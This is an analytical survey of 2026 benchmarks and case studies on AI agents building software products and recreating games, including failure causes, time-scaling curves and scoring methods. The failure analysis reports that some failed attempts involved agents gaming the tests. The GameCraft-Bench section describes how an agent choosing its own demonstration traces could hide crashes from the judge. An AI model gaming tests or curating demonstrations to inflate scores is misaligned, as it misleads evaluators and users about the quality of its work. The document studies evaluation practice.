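The paper left the web products out of its analysis of failures. *SWE-Marathon-Ext* (Chauhan, Varia and colleagues, 2026) covered them in August with 12 new tasks, each to build a working imitation of a well-known product such as Calendly, Shopify, HubSpot or Notion. The specification describes in detail the interface that other programs use and leaves the architecture to the agent. It also names the product, so a model can fill gaps from what it already knows. Half the score comes from 39 to 187 automated tests per product,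 and the other half from an AI agent that opens the finished product in a browser and tries to complete ordinary tasks with it.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74%, GPT-5.5 73%, Grok 4.5 67% and Claude Opus 4.8 65%, while the other four models scored between 27% and 42%. These scores are the average share of checks each model passed, so they can't be compared with the 30% ceiling in the original benchmark, which counts only complete solutions.

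Each specification includes one difficult feature that is central to the product. The agents mostly managed logins and creating and editing records, but failed at these central features. In 22 of 24 attempts at Shopify, two customers could both buy the last item in stock. In 16 of 24 attempts at Calendly, two people could book the same slot, and 18 of the 24 offered appointments during the hour that is skipped when the clocks go forward. One user can miss all of these bugs in a short demonstration.

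The published comparison probably exaggerates the gap between easy and hard features. Chauhan and colleagues compared the group of tests that agents did best on with the group they did worst on, which would show some difference even if all features were equally hard. They report 0% on the hard feature for Zapier and HubSpot and 2% for Notion. The same three figures appear in their breakdown for browser and usability tests, so the low scores may reflect a poor interface more than failed business logic. The overselling and double-booking counts don't have this weakness.

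FrontierSWE has the longest time limit of the group, at up to 20 hours per attempt. The company Proximal launched it with 17 tasks in April 2026, and a second version followed in September. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, the second version has 34 tasks in software implementation, performance, scientific computing, visual reasoning and AI research. One task is to rebuild the version-control program git in the language Zig, and another is to train a weather-forecasting model. Agents make five attempts at each task, so a full evaluation of one model can take 3,400 hours of agent time.

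Each attempt receives a score from 0% to 100%, and the headline score averages these over all attempts and tasks. A headline score of 50% could mean that an agent finished half the tasks or that it got halfway through every task. The leaderboard also shows the best and worst of the five attempts, which helps readers see whether an agent does well reliably or by luck.

### How long builds fail

*SWE-Marathon* has the most systematic count of what goes wrong. It used GPT-5.5 to read 526 failed attempts at ten of the tasks and assign each a main cause. Wrong or broken code accounted for 41.6%, running out of time for 31.4%, stopping early for 7.6% and inadequate testing for 4.0%. The remaining 15.4% involved gaming the tests. These shares are only a rough guide, because they depend on one model's judgement and on a fixed order of priority for choosing the main cause when an attempt had several.

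Models sometimes stop before the program is finished. In one attempt to write a C compiler, Claude Opus 4.7 submitted its work as final after passing 778 of 780 visible tests, and it failed the whole task because of the remaining two. In *NL2Repo-Bench*, GPT-5 would set up part of a library and then wait for a user to tell it to go on, although no user was there. It never declared the work finished in 84.5% of tasks. A scaffold that replied "continue" might have raised its score of 21.7%, so that score partly reflects how GPT-5 behaves when left alone. Qwen3-Thinking, by contrast, declared 49% of its libraries finished within 100 rounds, usually when they were still far from working.

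Parts of a program in different files can work separately but not together. When GPT-5.5 built its version of HubSpot, which companies use to keep track of customers, the code behind the interface passed about 85% of the automated tests. But the browser agent could complete only about 14% of its tasks, because many features had no working connection to the interface. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes made the opposite mistake, building interfaces that reported success when the underlying record had not changed.

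Agents can also lose track of their own work. In *SWE-Marathon*, 32% of tool calls in the Terminus 2 scaffold exactly repeated an earlier call, and one agent made the same call 877 times in a row. Some repetition is sensible, because a file may have changed since the agent last read it. *SWE-Marathon* counts only 6% to 18% of calls, depending on the scaffold, as clear waste.

**Broken dependencies.** Ding and colleagues found many libraries that failed because Python could not import them. A typical mistake was leaving out the file that marks a folder as a package. The functions may be correct, but every test that imports them fails. In *Zero2Repo*, the scorers copy only the project folder into a fresh container, so a program that relies on something the agent installed elsewhere on the machine can pass the agent's own checks but fail the official ones.

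In one *SWE-Marathon* task, GLM 5.1 had three hours to build a Java language server, the tool that gives a code editor its suggestions and error messages. It used all the time but had barely started several of the 12 required functions. The benchmark does not tell agents how long they have, so GLM 5.1 couldn't have rationed its time properly, and the unfinished work is not clear evidence of poor planning.

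Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *LongCLI-Bench*, which tested agents on 20 long tasks from university courses and real work, some of them from scratch. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, solved 16.7%, and most tasks stalled before 30% of the steps were complete. Giving the agent a human plan, or guidance as it worked, helped considerably more than letting it try again with the test results. This fits the team's view that planning is a bottleneck, although a human plan may also contain the solution to a hard part of the task. Ding and colleagues found that models that made more use of a task-list tool tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71). This is weak support because they tested so few models, and GPT-5 finished near the bottom despite using the largest share of its calls on the tool.

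**Testing only what should work.** Another *SWE-Marathon* task is to extend an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level code format that web browsers can run. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote its own test loop, saw all 34,212 checks pass, and confidently submitted its work. The official tests included invalid programs that the interpreter had to reject, but the agent's own loop had silently accepted them. The web products had a similar weakness. In 23 of 24 attempts to recreate Notion, the product accepted malformed dates or other invalid values. Descriptions usually focus on what a program should do when it is used correctly, and agents seem to focus their tests on the same thing.

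### What a longer budget buys

More time helps an agent that is still making progress when it reaches the limit. Qwen3.8 Max submitted programs for only six of the 17 *Zero2Repo* tasks, but all six passed every test. Ten of its other attempts hit the two-hour limit. It might have done much better with four hours, though five of the six tasks it solved were easy enough that most other agents solved them too.

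For other agents, the gains stop sooner. When Ding and colleagues capped the number of rounds for Sonnet 4.5, its score rose steadily between 50 and 200 rounds and hardly at all after that. In *SWE-Marathon*, when attempts at the same task are ranked by token use, the lowest fifth succeeded 11.3% of the time and the highest fifth 8.3%. As in *BeyondSWE*, agents often use many tokens because they are stuck, so this doesn't mean that a larger budget does harm.

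The largest study of the question is ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), from a research group at the Chinese technology company ByteDance. It has 134 tasks, of which 36 are software engineering and the rest range from scientific analysis to mathematical proof. The main experiment gave five models three attempts of 12 hours at each task. During an attempt, the agent could repeatedly submit its work to a hidden judge and receive a score or other feedback. The researchers recorded the best score so far and averaged it over all the tasks. The resulting curves closely follow this formula, known as a log-sigmoid:

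S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here *t* is the time the agent has spent and S(t) is the average best score by then. S_max is the level at which the curve flattens out, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half that level, and β (beta) determines how steeply the score rises around that point. The curve looks like a flattened S when time is on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same distance.

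Claude Opus 4.8's published average score was 39.0 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 49.8 after eight. Solving the formula for those three values gives an S_max of about 54, a t_mid of about 50 minutes and a β of about 1.06. The formula then predicts 51.3 for 12 hours, the same as the published score. If the same curve held for 72 hours, the score would reach only about 53.8, which is 2.5 points more for working six times as long.

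The choice of model mattered more than how long it ran. Opus 4.8 scored higher after two hours than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 31.0 after 12 hours. Newer models also improved faster during a run. On 18 tasks where models started from similar scores, the gain over two hours was about eight times as large for GPT-5.5 (April 2026) as for GPT-5-Codex (September 2025).

On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 in one continuous 12-hour run, compared with 36.1 for the best of six separate two-hour runs. The longer run therefore did more than give the agent extra chances to succeed, because the agent was also using what it had learned earlier. Increasing the context window from 200,000 to a million tokens raised Opus 4.8's score after 12 hours by 4.4 points on a set of 42 tasks.

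*EdgeBench* offers a theory for the curve's shape. It treats a task as a network of small gains, where securing one makes neighbouring ones easier to reach. If *x* is the share of attainable points the agent has secured so far, the rate of progress is proportional to *x*(1 − *x*). Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little remains. The theory uses the logarithm of time because it assumes that each further step in difficulty multiplies the amount the agent has to search. The formula follows from these assumptions, but the researchers did not measure such a network in any real task.

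The close fit is also weaker evidence than it looks. A best-so-far score never falls, and averaging over many tasks smooths out the jumps, so several curves with three adjustable numbers will fit well. The log-sigmoid missed the data by 0.390 points on a 100-point scale, while three other S-shaped curves missed by 0.398 to 0.404. Even a line that rises by the same amount with every doubling of time missed by only 0.717. The data therefore show that gains shrink, but they barely distinguish one S-curve from another, and the choice of curve matters most for forecasts beyond the measured period.

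There is also much less evidence for long runs than for short ones. The 72-hour curves cover 18 tasks and two models, while the 28-hour curves cover 80 tasks and four models. The average also doesn't predict how a single project will go. In one 12-hour attempt to reconstruct a gravitational-wave signal, GPT-5.5 made 224 submissions, and only 27 of them raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. Someone watching that run would have seen long periods without progress, with no smooth curve to help them judge whether it was worth continuing.

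The *EdgeBench* agents could consult a judge while they worked. An agent in *Zero2Repo* gets no score until it has finished, and most users who ask for a new program have no hidden test suite to provide. The formula doesn't predict how quickly a program improves when the agent has to find its own mistakes.

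## Recreating Slay the Spire and Balatro in a terminal

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 recreated the card games Slay the Spire and Balatro, and METR judged the results by playing them. Nikola Jurkovic, who ran the experiment, described it on 3 March in METR's *Notes*, a series of informal updates that get less review than the organisation's other research. He wanted tasks that would show the upper limit of what agents could do, and he expected these two to be far beyond them. Instead, the agent produced rough versions that he could play much like the originals. He listed more than 20 faults and found others when he looked again in July.

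### The games and the shortened versions

Slay the Spire came out in 2019. The player climbs a tower one room at a time, choosing a route on a branching map through fights, shops, rest sites and chance encounters called events. On each turn of a fight, the player draws a hand of cards, spends a few points of energy to play some of them, and can see what each enemy will do next. The player also collects more cards, relics with lasting effects, and potions that work once. A player who loses all their health starts again from the bottom.

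In Balatro (2024), players score points by playing poker hands. In each round, called a blind, the player must reach a target score with a limited number of hands and discards. Three blinds make an ante, and the player wins by completing the eighth ante. A hand's score is its chips multiplied by its "mult". Most of the strategy comes from the 150 joker cards, which change those two numbers or the game's rules. Between rounds, players can visit a shop to buy jokers, packs of other cards, and permanent upgrades called vouchers.

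Jurkovic chose games that suit a language model. Nearly everything a player needs to know is text, so a terminal can display it. Nothing depends on reaction time or movement on the screen. The rules are precise, and fan wikis describe them in detail. The agent also did not have to design the games itself. Slay the Spire's developers used many playtesters and data from real games to decide which cards to keep, and an agent that copies the card list benefits from that work.

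He also cut the games down. For Slay the Spire he asked for only the starting character, one of four. Each character has a separate pool of about 75 cards, so this removed more than 200 cards and their interactions. For Balatro he asked for one of the 15 starting decks, which removed much less, because a deck mainly changes the opening conditions and the same jokers appear with every deck. Both specifications left out unlockable content, saved games, profiles and settings, and the Balatro one also left out endless mode.

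### The runs and what they cost

Jurkovic used the first scaffold he tried, a plain loop, and expected it to fail in ways that would show him what to improve. Each run had internet access, a 64,000-token context window with compaction, and a limit of 60 million tokens. He assessed the agent's first attempt at Slay the Spire and its second at Balatro.

METR published the token counts and put the cost at about $20 for Slay the Spire and $6 for Balatro. This table splits those costs by token type using Anthropic's list prices for Opus 4.6, which are $5 per million tokens for new input, $0.50 for cache reads, $6.25 for cache writes and $25 for output. These prices reproduce METR's totals.

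| Type of token | Slay the Spire | Cost | Balatro | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 173,485 | $0.87 | 4,444 | $0.02 |
| Cache reads (text processed earlier and sent again) | 25,357,081 | $12.68 | 4,148,073 | $2.07 |
| Cache writes (text stored for later calls) | 277,138 | $1.73 | 128,291 | $0.80 |
| Output | 191,676 | $4.79 | 117,163 | $2.93 |
| Total | 25,999,380 | about $20 | 4,397,971 | about $6 |

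Cache reads made up 97.5% of the tokens in the Slay the Spire run but only 63% of its cost. Without the discount for cached text, the run would have cost about $134. Output, which included the model's reasoning and commands as well as the game's code, accounted for about a quarter of the cost.

The Balatro run used about a sixth as many tokens as the Slay the Spire run, though the model wrote 61% as much text. Most of the difference in token use came from the model rereading text.

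The agent used 43% of its token allowance on Slay the Spire and 7% on Balatro, so a shortage of tokens can't explain the faults. Like the agents in ProgramBench, it stopped with many faults still to fix.

### Faults and how a tester would find them

Jurkovic played the Slay the Spire recreation for about two hours. He found the fights very recognisable and beat the final boss. In Balatro, he played one run to the end of the eighth ante and noticed no major mistakes in how jokers affected the score. Some quite intricate effects also worked. For example, the joker Spare Trousers grows stronger each time the player plays a hand containing two pairs, and the program correctly detected these hands, updated the joker and carried the new value into later rounds.

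He lists each game's faults screen by screen. Sorting them by what it takes to notice them shows more clearly what a short trial can miss.

| What reveals the fault | Slay the Spire | Balatro |
|---|---|---|
| A first look | The map is hard to navigate and doesn't show clearly which rooms connect; floor numbers start at 0 | Joker descriptions in a large card pack are cut off; the score appears only as a total, without each card's contribution |
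| About two hours of play | The shop lets the player remove two cards instead of one and sells six cards instead of seven; damage figures on cards don't update | The shop sells two vouchers per ante instead of one; one card, The Fool, does nothing; skipping a blind earns no reward |
| Checking the code against a list of the game's contents | Some potions and many events are missing | None reported |
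| Knowing the original well | Two cards have slightly wrong effects; slimes split at the wrong moment; a boss lacks its special power; some opening bonuses don't exist in the real game | The Death card copies a card's rank but not its other properties; one voucher fills a pack with copies of a single card instead of guaranteeing one |

The boundaries are loose, since an expert would notice some of these faults within minutes. But a newcomer would never report the boss's missing power. In the original, Time Eater ends the player's turn after every 12 cards. Without that power, the boss is easier, but nothing on the screen looks wrong.

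Missing content is even harder to find by playing, because the game chooses events at random. If an event normally appears in one run out of ten, a tester who plays two complete runs has an 81% chance of missing it even if it is in the game. Not seeing it is therefore almost no evidence that the programmer left it out. Jurkovic found some of the major faults with the help of Claude Code, though he doesn't specify which in his note. He also used cheats to reach the final boss sooner, so the middle of the game probably got less testing than two hours of play would suggest.

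Some of the faults came from Jurkovic's specification, which left out one mechanic, the reward for skipping a blind. He also mostly blamed the specification for the missing score breakdown and for the player's inability to look through the deck during a round.

### The update of July 2026

On 27 July 2026, Jurkovic added an update to the top of his note, saying that he had examined the Slay the Spire program more deeply and found moderate problems he had missed in March. Most of them take time, close inspection or an experienced player to notice. He wrote that this matched his general impression that AI models' work often looks good at first and worse the longer one examines it. He thought one could learn more from a first look at human work.

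He left the rest of the note as it was and did not say how many new problems he had found or exactly what they were. The update covers only Slay the Spire. Balatro has the shorter list of faults, but he did not inspect it again, and he had not tested it very deeply the first time.

His impression has a plausible explanation. A person who builds a polished combat screen has usually spent weeks working on the rules behind it, so the polish suggests that the rest of the game works too. But a model can produce a convincing screen in minutes, even if the code underneath doesn't work.

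*GameReplica* (Qiao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a similar task, using 25 web-based puzzle and board games, including Sokoban and Reversi, each with five levels of difficulty. The agents could click, type and take screenshots, but they couldn't see the rules or the code. They had to work out how each game behaved, build a copy and write down the rules they had found. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of six models, scored 93.1 out of 100 for appearance, 67.4 for the rules its code implemented and 54.2 for the rules it wrote down. The other five models scored much lower, but they also did best on appearance and worst on the rules they wrote down.

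Some of that gap may come from the scoring. Qiao and colleagues judged appearance and rules with different checklists, and the appearance checklist could be easier. They also had no human programmers do the same tasks, so the claim that first impressions of human work are more reliable still rests on Jurkovic's experience.

### The full games and newer models

After the agent succeeded at the shortened versions, Jurkovic asked it to recreate the full games. Its first attempt at Slay the Spire had obvious flaws in the progression system, and its first attempt at Balatro had an interface so broken that he could not play the game.

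These failures limit what the March results show, though one attempt at each game is little evidence of what the model could not do. The first attempt at the shortened Balatro also had a poor interface, and a clearer description was enough to produce a playable game on the second. Jurkovic reports no second attempt at the full versions.

As of 30 November 2026, METR's research notes included no repeat with a newer model. Opus 4.6 is no longer a leading model, so the two runs are best read as a record of what a leading model could do in early 2026. Epoch AI's SpireClimb, described in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026), tests how well models play the original game, not whether they can rebuild it.

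More recently, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Game*, built 41 other games in the Godot engine to serve as originals. In one task, the agent gets a full design document, the artwork and gameplay video of the original. Claude Opus 5 had the best overall score, 59.68 out of 100. It scored 91.94 for playability, which mostly reflects whether the agent could demonstrate working features in its own game, but 32.96 for mechanics.

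The second figure can't be read as the share of rules that worked, because part of the mechanics score comes from replaying key presses recorded in the original game, with the original timing. If the character runs slightly faster in the copy, it may miss a jump and cause the copy to fail the check, even though a human player would adjust without noticing. This would affect turn-based card games less. Still, the result is similar to the one in March, in that the game runs and responds but differs from the original in its details.

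### Scoring a recreation by its mechanics

Jurkovic lists the faults he found but not how many things he tried, so a reader can't tell whether the agent got 95% of Slay the Spire right or 60%. A tester can estimate that share by listing the original game's mechanics, drawing a random sample, and checking each sampled mechanic in both the original and the recreation.

Each item on the list should be a single rule that the copy either follows or breaks. "The shop sells seven cards" is specific enough to check, but "the shop works" is too vague. Qiao and colleagues sort such rules into six groups: appearance, permitted actions, changes in the game's state, limits, endings, and the starting layout. These groups also help a tester notice gaps in the list.

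*GameLogicBench* (2026), another benchmark of game programming, has a useful test for whether an item is precise enough. It includes a mechanic only if a correct version must produce one particular value, follow a legal order of events, or keep some quantity constant. The number of cards in the shop is a value. Astrolabe, a relic that did nothing in Jurkovic's copy, involves an order of events because the player chooses three cards before the game transforms and upgrades them. Shuffling the discard pile back into the draw pile should keep the total number of cards constant. The unreadable map would pass these checks if its rooms connected correctly, so the interface needs a separate score from people who try to use it.

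The list has to come from the original game, not from the specification given to the agent. A list based on Jurkovic's specification would have left out the reward for skipping a blind, as the agent did. The tester can mark which items the specification asked for, and report separately how well the agent followed the specification and how closely the result matches the real game.

Testing several hundred rules by hand could take days, so a tester checks a sample. The sample should be random because a tester who picks from memory will tend to choose famous cards and common situations. Wikis and forums discuss these most, so a model is more likely to get them right.

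For each item, the tester puts both games in the same situation, takes the same action and compares the results. Cheats that give the player a particular card or relic save a lot of time. Random features need repeated trials, since two shops will offer different cards even if both programs are correct. Chen and colleagues also run each demonstration a second time with no input and give no credit for a result that still occurs.

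Running the game in this way finds more defects than watching video of it. Chen and colleagues compared two automatic methods with human judgements of 1,200 behaviours in 100 games built by agents. Scripted checks that operated the game and read its internal state caught 94% of the defects, while a model that watched video caught 75%. The scripted checks also raised fewer false alarms.

The tester then reports coverage, the share of sampled mechanics that exist in the copy, and correctness, the share of those existing mechanics that behave as they do in the original. The tester can often check whether a mechanic exists by searching the code, but has to run the copy to judge how the mechanic behaves. The numbers in this example are invented.

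| Part of the game (invented example) | Mechanics in the original | Sampled | Present in the copy | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 100 | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| Relics | 100 | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Events | 50 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Enemies | 50 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Shop and map rules | 25 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 325 | 65 | 57 | 42 |

Coverage is 57 out of 65, or 88%, and correctness is 42 out of 57, or 74%. Multiplied together, they show that the copy correctly reproduces about 65% of the original. With a sample of 65, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 65), or about 12 percentage points either way. The true margin is slightly smaller because the tester has checked a fifth of the whole list. The figures for a single row are much less certain, but four events out of ten is low enough to justify checking the rest.

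A combined score of 65% could also come from a game with every mechanic present but a third of them wrong, or from one with a third missing and the rest correct. The first game needs fixes to existing code, while the second needs more code. The balance between these problems differs by model. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, omitted requirements made up 56% of the problems in GPT-5.6 Luna's games and 37% of those in Opus 5's, but the largest group in GLM 5.3 Flash's games was faulty game logic, at 52%. *GameCraft-Bench* (2026), which has agents build complete games, reports a related difference between Claude Opus 4.7's scores for core mechanics (55%) and depth of content (39%).

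Qiao and colleagues class 88% of Opus 4.8's copies as "Faithful", but a copy needs only 60 out of 100 for appearance and an average of 50 on the two rule scores to qualify. Many players would not call a game faithful if half its rules were missing or wrong.

Before starting, the tester has to decide whether a partly correct item, such as the Death card that copies only the rank, earns half a point or none, and how to treat mechanics that matter more than the rest. In a simple count, a fight that never ends lowers the score no more than a mislabelled potion does, so it makes sense to test every essential step of a run and sample only from the rest. A second tester should repeat some of the checks, especially if the first one wrote the specification, as Jurkovic did.

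Testing every mechanic separately will still miss faults that appear only in combination. Two relics may each work alone but fail together, and a hundred relics form 4,950 pairs. A tester can also check a random sample of pairs, but someone who has played the original for years will have a better idea of which combinations are likely to break.

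## Games made from a single prompt and how they are scored

METR's researcher wrote a detailed specification for each card game and then played the result. Most public claims about AI-built games come with less evidence than that. Between June and November 2026, users posted games that they said a new model had built from a single prompt, usually with a short video and sometimes with a link to play. Over the same months, research groups published benchmarks in which agents build games and an automatic procedure scores them. The posted games look far better than the benchmark scores would lead a reader to expect, partly because people post the games that turned out well, while a benchmark averages over every attempt, including games that no player could finish.

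### Browser games built with Claude Opus 5

*Claude Opus 5 pushes prompt-to-game AI from rough color blocks* (Kobsik, 2 August 2026) describes a first-person shooter, a submarine game, a kart racer and a Minecraft clone. Users had generated each game from a single prompt in the previous few days.

A 3D game normally loads models, textures and sounds from separate files that people made or bought. In these demonstrations, the language model wrote the shapes, the surfaces and sometimes the music as code. A JavaScript library called Three.js draws the result in the browser, and a whole game can fit in one HTML file. Anyone who has the file can open it and change the game. Google's Genie 3 generates a world as a stream of images, so there is no comparable file to edit.

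Matt Shumer's shooter imitates Call of Duty. He says he used no outside assets, and he published his prompt and the source code. Pankaj Kumar's Minecraft clone has an endless generated world with 15 types of landscape, a survival mode and a creative mode. Building it took 25 million tokens, about as many as METR's run on Slay the Spire used.

Most of what Kobsik reports about how well these games work comes from the people who made them. Alex Ermolov, for example, said his snowboarding game had no visual glitches on the first run. Some users also gave the same prompt to several models. One asked three models for a Roman ballista, and another asked four models for three physics scenes, including a wrecking ball that hits an apartment block. Each user chose the prompts and judged the results, and both preferred Opus 5. Using the same prompt makes such comparisons fairer, but Kobsik points out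 that they lack standard tasks, a rating scale and control over the number of attempts.

### Four games that Simon Willison enjoyed

Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, argues in *The October inflection point for vibe game development* (2026) that models had long been able to produce something that looks like a game, but that the games became fun to play in October 2026. In a few weeks, he had made four that he enjoyed, without ever looking at the code, and he credits Claude Opus 5.5 in particular.

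One of them, Tree Appreciator, clearly came from a single prompt. Willison used the ordinary Claude chat interface to ask for a game about the differences between two computer-generated trees, and told the model to think hard about making it fun and beautiful. The model returned a working spot-the-difference game. Willison published the game and the whole conversation.

Emberwick took more requests. It began as a demo of a fantasy role-playing game seen from above, in which a wall turns transparent when the player enters a building. Willison liked the village but found the land too flat, so he asked for hills, two basements joined by a tunnel, and a mountain cave with a sleeping troll. For the fourth version of another game, Battle Drones, he told the model to "Make it a LOT more fun", and he reports that it did.

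That instruction reflects Willison's judgement that the game could be more enjoyable, though it contains no design idea. An agent working alone would have had to make that judgement itself.

Willison judged the games himself, though he says several people he met at a conference had similar experiences. He also thinks GPT-6 Astra isn't yet as good as Opus 5.5 at making games fun. He presents this as an impression and says he hasn't done an exhaustive study.

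### A beat 'em up from a child's drawings

In a beat 'em up, players walk through a series of stages and fight groups of enemies. Lex Toumbourou's young nephew Aiden wanted one for his birthday and drew the design himself, with five heroes based on his family and 12 bosses. In *Fable 5.2 One-Shotted My Nephew's Dream Game*, Toumbourou (2026) describes two attempts to build it.

He finished the first game in June, starting from a ready-made template for side-scrolling games and working mostly with Claude Code running Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. His screenshot shows one hero fighting two skeletons on a plain green field. He thought the game wasn't worth playing for more than a couple of minutes.

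Later in the year, Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 worked on the game overnight from one long prompt. It threw away most of the old code and produced a new game with about 175 images and 140 audio clips. The agent added cutscenes, crates to smash and an ending, none of which Toumbourou had asked for. It also wrote a bot that played through all 12 stages, and checked the screenshots for problems.

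The family then played it with four controllers, and Aiden said it was exactly as he had imagined. They soon wanted changes, such as a smash attack for his older brother's character and a stronger special weapon for Aiden's own. Toumbourou passed these requests on to Claude, along with photographs of relatives to add as characters.

Toumbourou calls the result "one-shotted", but besides the prompt, the agent had Aiden's drawings, the existing project, some finished villains, an OpenAI image generator, a sound-effects service from ElevenLabs, and permission to use anything it found online. Toumbourou had also had months to learn from Aiden what the first version lacked. The improvement since June therefore can't all be credited to the newer model.

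The child's delight is good evidence that the game succeeded as a birthday present, but weaker evidence of how it compares with a commercial game, since the players were relatives of the developer and several of them appeared in the game.

### What a video leaves out

A viewer can't tell how many attempts came before the one on screen. Even if every user posts honestly, the posts will make the model look better than it is. Suppose a model produces a striking game once in 20 attempts and 200 people each try once. About ten will have something worth posting. None of those ten discarded a failed attempt, but someone who sees only their posts will think the model nearly always succeeds.

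The choice of request may matter even more than the number of attempts. *OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models 84 tasks in Roblox Studio, the program developers use to build Roblox games, and ran each model on each task 16 times. The best model solved 51.7% of the tasks on a single attempt and 39.4% of them five times out of five. If every task had been equally hard, its chance of five successes in a row would have been about 4% (0.517⁵). The model therefore solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely or never. If the same is true of whole games, a user who finds a request that suits the model can repeat the success without hiding any failures, while a slightly different request might fail every time.

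Videos can also hide follow-up prompts. Emberwick would look like the product of one request if Willison had shown only its latest version.

A clip of a minute or two can't show what happens after ten minutes either. The player may run out of new enemies, lose a saved game or reach a door that never opens. METR's researcher was still finding faults in Slay the Spire months after playing it for two hours. A clip also may not reveal whether a clone's rules match the original's. A video of a Minecraft clone may show convincing hills and caves, but a viewer would have to try the crafting recipes to know whether they work correctly.

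Some makers answer part of this criticism by publishing more than a video.

| What the maker publishes | What a reader can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A video | How the game looks, and that these scenes ran at least once | How it feels to play, and everything off camera |
| A playable build | Controls, depth, rules, and whether the game has a reachable ending | How many prompts and attempts it took |
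| The prompt | What the user asked for, and how often other people get a similar result | Whether the user sent other prompts as well |
| The source code | Missing content and files copied from elsewhere | Which parts a person wrote or repaired |
| The full session record | Follow-ups, outside tools and the agent's own tests | Other sessions that the maker discarded |

Tree Appreciator is the best documented of these games, with a build, a prompt and a full conversation. Willison also keeps the early versions of Emberwick online, so readers can see what each round of requests added. Toumbourou published his prompt and a playable game, but the online build presumably includes the changes his family asked for, so it probably no longer shows what the agent made overnight.

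If other people ran Shumer's published shooter prompt ten more times and released every result, they would show whether his result was typical. The ten runs would cost about $200 in total if each cost about as much as METR's Slay the Spire run.

### How replayed input becomes a score

*GameCraft-Bench* scores every attempt by the same procedure. Each of its 140 tasks is to build a complete 2D game in Godot, a free game engine, and the tasks cover 15 types of game. Twelve long-time game players wrote the tasks. For each one, they described the experience the player should have, wrote a hidden rubric of up to 24 requirements, and built a minimal version of the game to make sure that every requirement could be seen on screen.

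An agent has two hours, a library of free artwork and a tool for taking screenshots. It must submit the game together with one to ten input traces, which are lists of timed key presses and mouse clicks. Scoring then has five steps:

1. The scoring program launches the game. If the game doesn't start, or none of the traces is readable, the score is zero.
2. For each trace, the program starts a fresh copy of the game, replays the input and records the screen.
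3. It takes two frames per second from at most 20 seconds of each recording.
4. GPT-5.5, acting as the judge, looks at the frames and gives each requirement a mark from 0 to 1.
5. The program combines the marks from different traces. It takes the best mark for things that need to happen only once, and the average for qualities that should last throughout the game, such as readable text.

The final score is:

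Score = BUILD × (0.15M + 0.35D + 0.15V + 0.35A)

BUILD is 1 if the game passes the first step and 0 if it fails. M stands for core mechanics, D for depth of content, V for functional visuals (whether the player can see what is going on) and A for art and presentation.

Claude Opus 4.7 led *GameCraft-Bench*'s June 2026 leaderboard with 41.46%, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 39.49% and Kimi K2.6 with 30.65%. Opus 4.7 scored 55.34% for mechanics, 42.78% for functional visuals, 39.48% for depth and 36.86% for art. The scoring formula gives the most weight to depth and art, Opus 4.7's two weakest categories, but equal weights would have raised its total only to 43.6%.

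The task writers reserved full marks for work good enough to publish, so these figures are not the share of games that worked. In one tactics game, the first mechanics requirement is that the player can select a unit and move it to a permitted square. If this works perfectly but the units are plain coloured shapes, the mark can't go above 0.5 out of 1. The mechanics score therefore includes some judgement of the artwork, and 55% probably understates the share of rules that worked.

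Card games were Opus 4.7's weakest type, at 33.78%, even though METR had chosen card games because they suit a language model. Their mechanics were about as good as in its other games, at 54.67%, but they scored lower on depth (26.25%) and especially on functional visuals (18.48%). A text-only terminal version avoids much of the work of arranging readable cards on a screen. However, the benchmark has only five card games, so one or two bad ones could account for much of the difference.

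### Letting the agent choose the demonstration

*GameCraft-Bench* asks agents for their own traces because every agent designs different controls and levels. Without those traces, the scorer would have to learn each game before testing it, and might fail a good game because it played badly.

The drawback is that the agent decides what the judge sees. It can show a fight that works and leave out one that crashes. Ten 20-second traces add up to 200 seconds of play, none of which has to come from late in the game. The agent can also define named scenarios that load a particular moment, such as a battle just before victory. This shows advanced content quickly, but it doesn't prove that a player could reach that moment from the title screen.

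Sampled frames also make it hard to tell what caused an event, because a door that opens by itself looks the same as one the player opened. *SWE-Game* guards against this by replaying games without input.

Some agents lose marks because they demonstrate their games badly or not at all. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 2.15%, and its games often launched but had no valid trace. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored zero on five tasks for which it had built a working project but submitted no traces. These two models' scores partly measure whether the agent followed the submission instructions.

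The procedure can therefore overrate a game if its agent avoids the bugs, or underrate it if the agent doesn't show the best features. A second set of traces, recorded by people who had played each game for 15 minutes, would show which error is more common.

### How far people checked the judge

The judge is consistent. When the team had GPT-5.5 score the same recordings ten times, its scores typically varied by half a point or less out of 100. But a judge can make the same mistake every time, so the team also compared its scores with human judgments.

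That check covered only 13 of Kimi K2.6's games, all of them card, idle or racing games. People gave them an average score of 22.69%, while the judge gave them 26.02%. The scores were nearly the same for card games, but the judge scored idle games, in which progress continues with little input from the player, 8.76 points higher than people did. Errors in opposite directions also partly cancel out in the overall averages. The judge's scores were more than five points too high for both depth and art, and nearly six points too low for functional visuals.

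Opus 4.7 leads GPT-5.5 by about two points, which is smaller than the average difference between the judge's scores and people's scores. GPT-5.5 was also the judge, so it scored its own games. It placed them second, which suggests no obvious favouritism, but only scores from another judge could rule it out.

The people in this check scored the same recordings as GPT-5.5 and didn't play the games, so their marks show how well the model interprets a recording, but not whether the recording represents the game fairly. The team calls the exercise preliminary and says the benchmark doesn't measure whether a game is fun. The judge also never hears the sound, which matters a lot in a rhythm game.

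### Edits, small programs and browser games

Other benchmarks measure narrower skills. *GameDevBench* (Chi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents an existing Godot project and one thing to add, such as a minimap or a walking animation made from supplied pictures. Its 333 tasks come from online tutorials, and the reference solutions change an average of 114 lines across about five files. A task counts as solved if the result passes automatic tests inside the engine.

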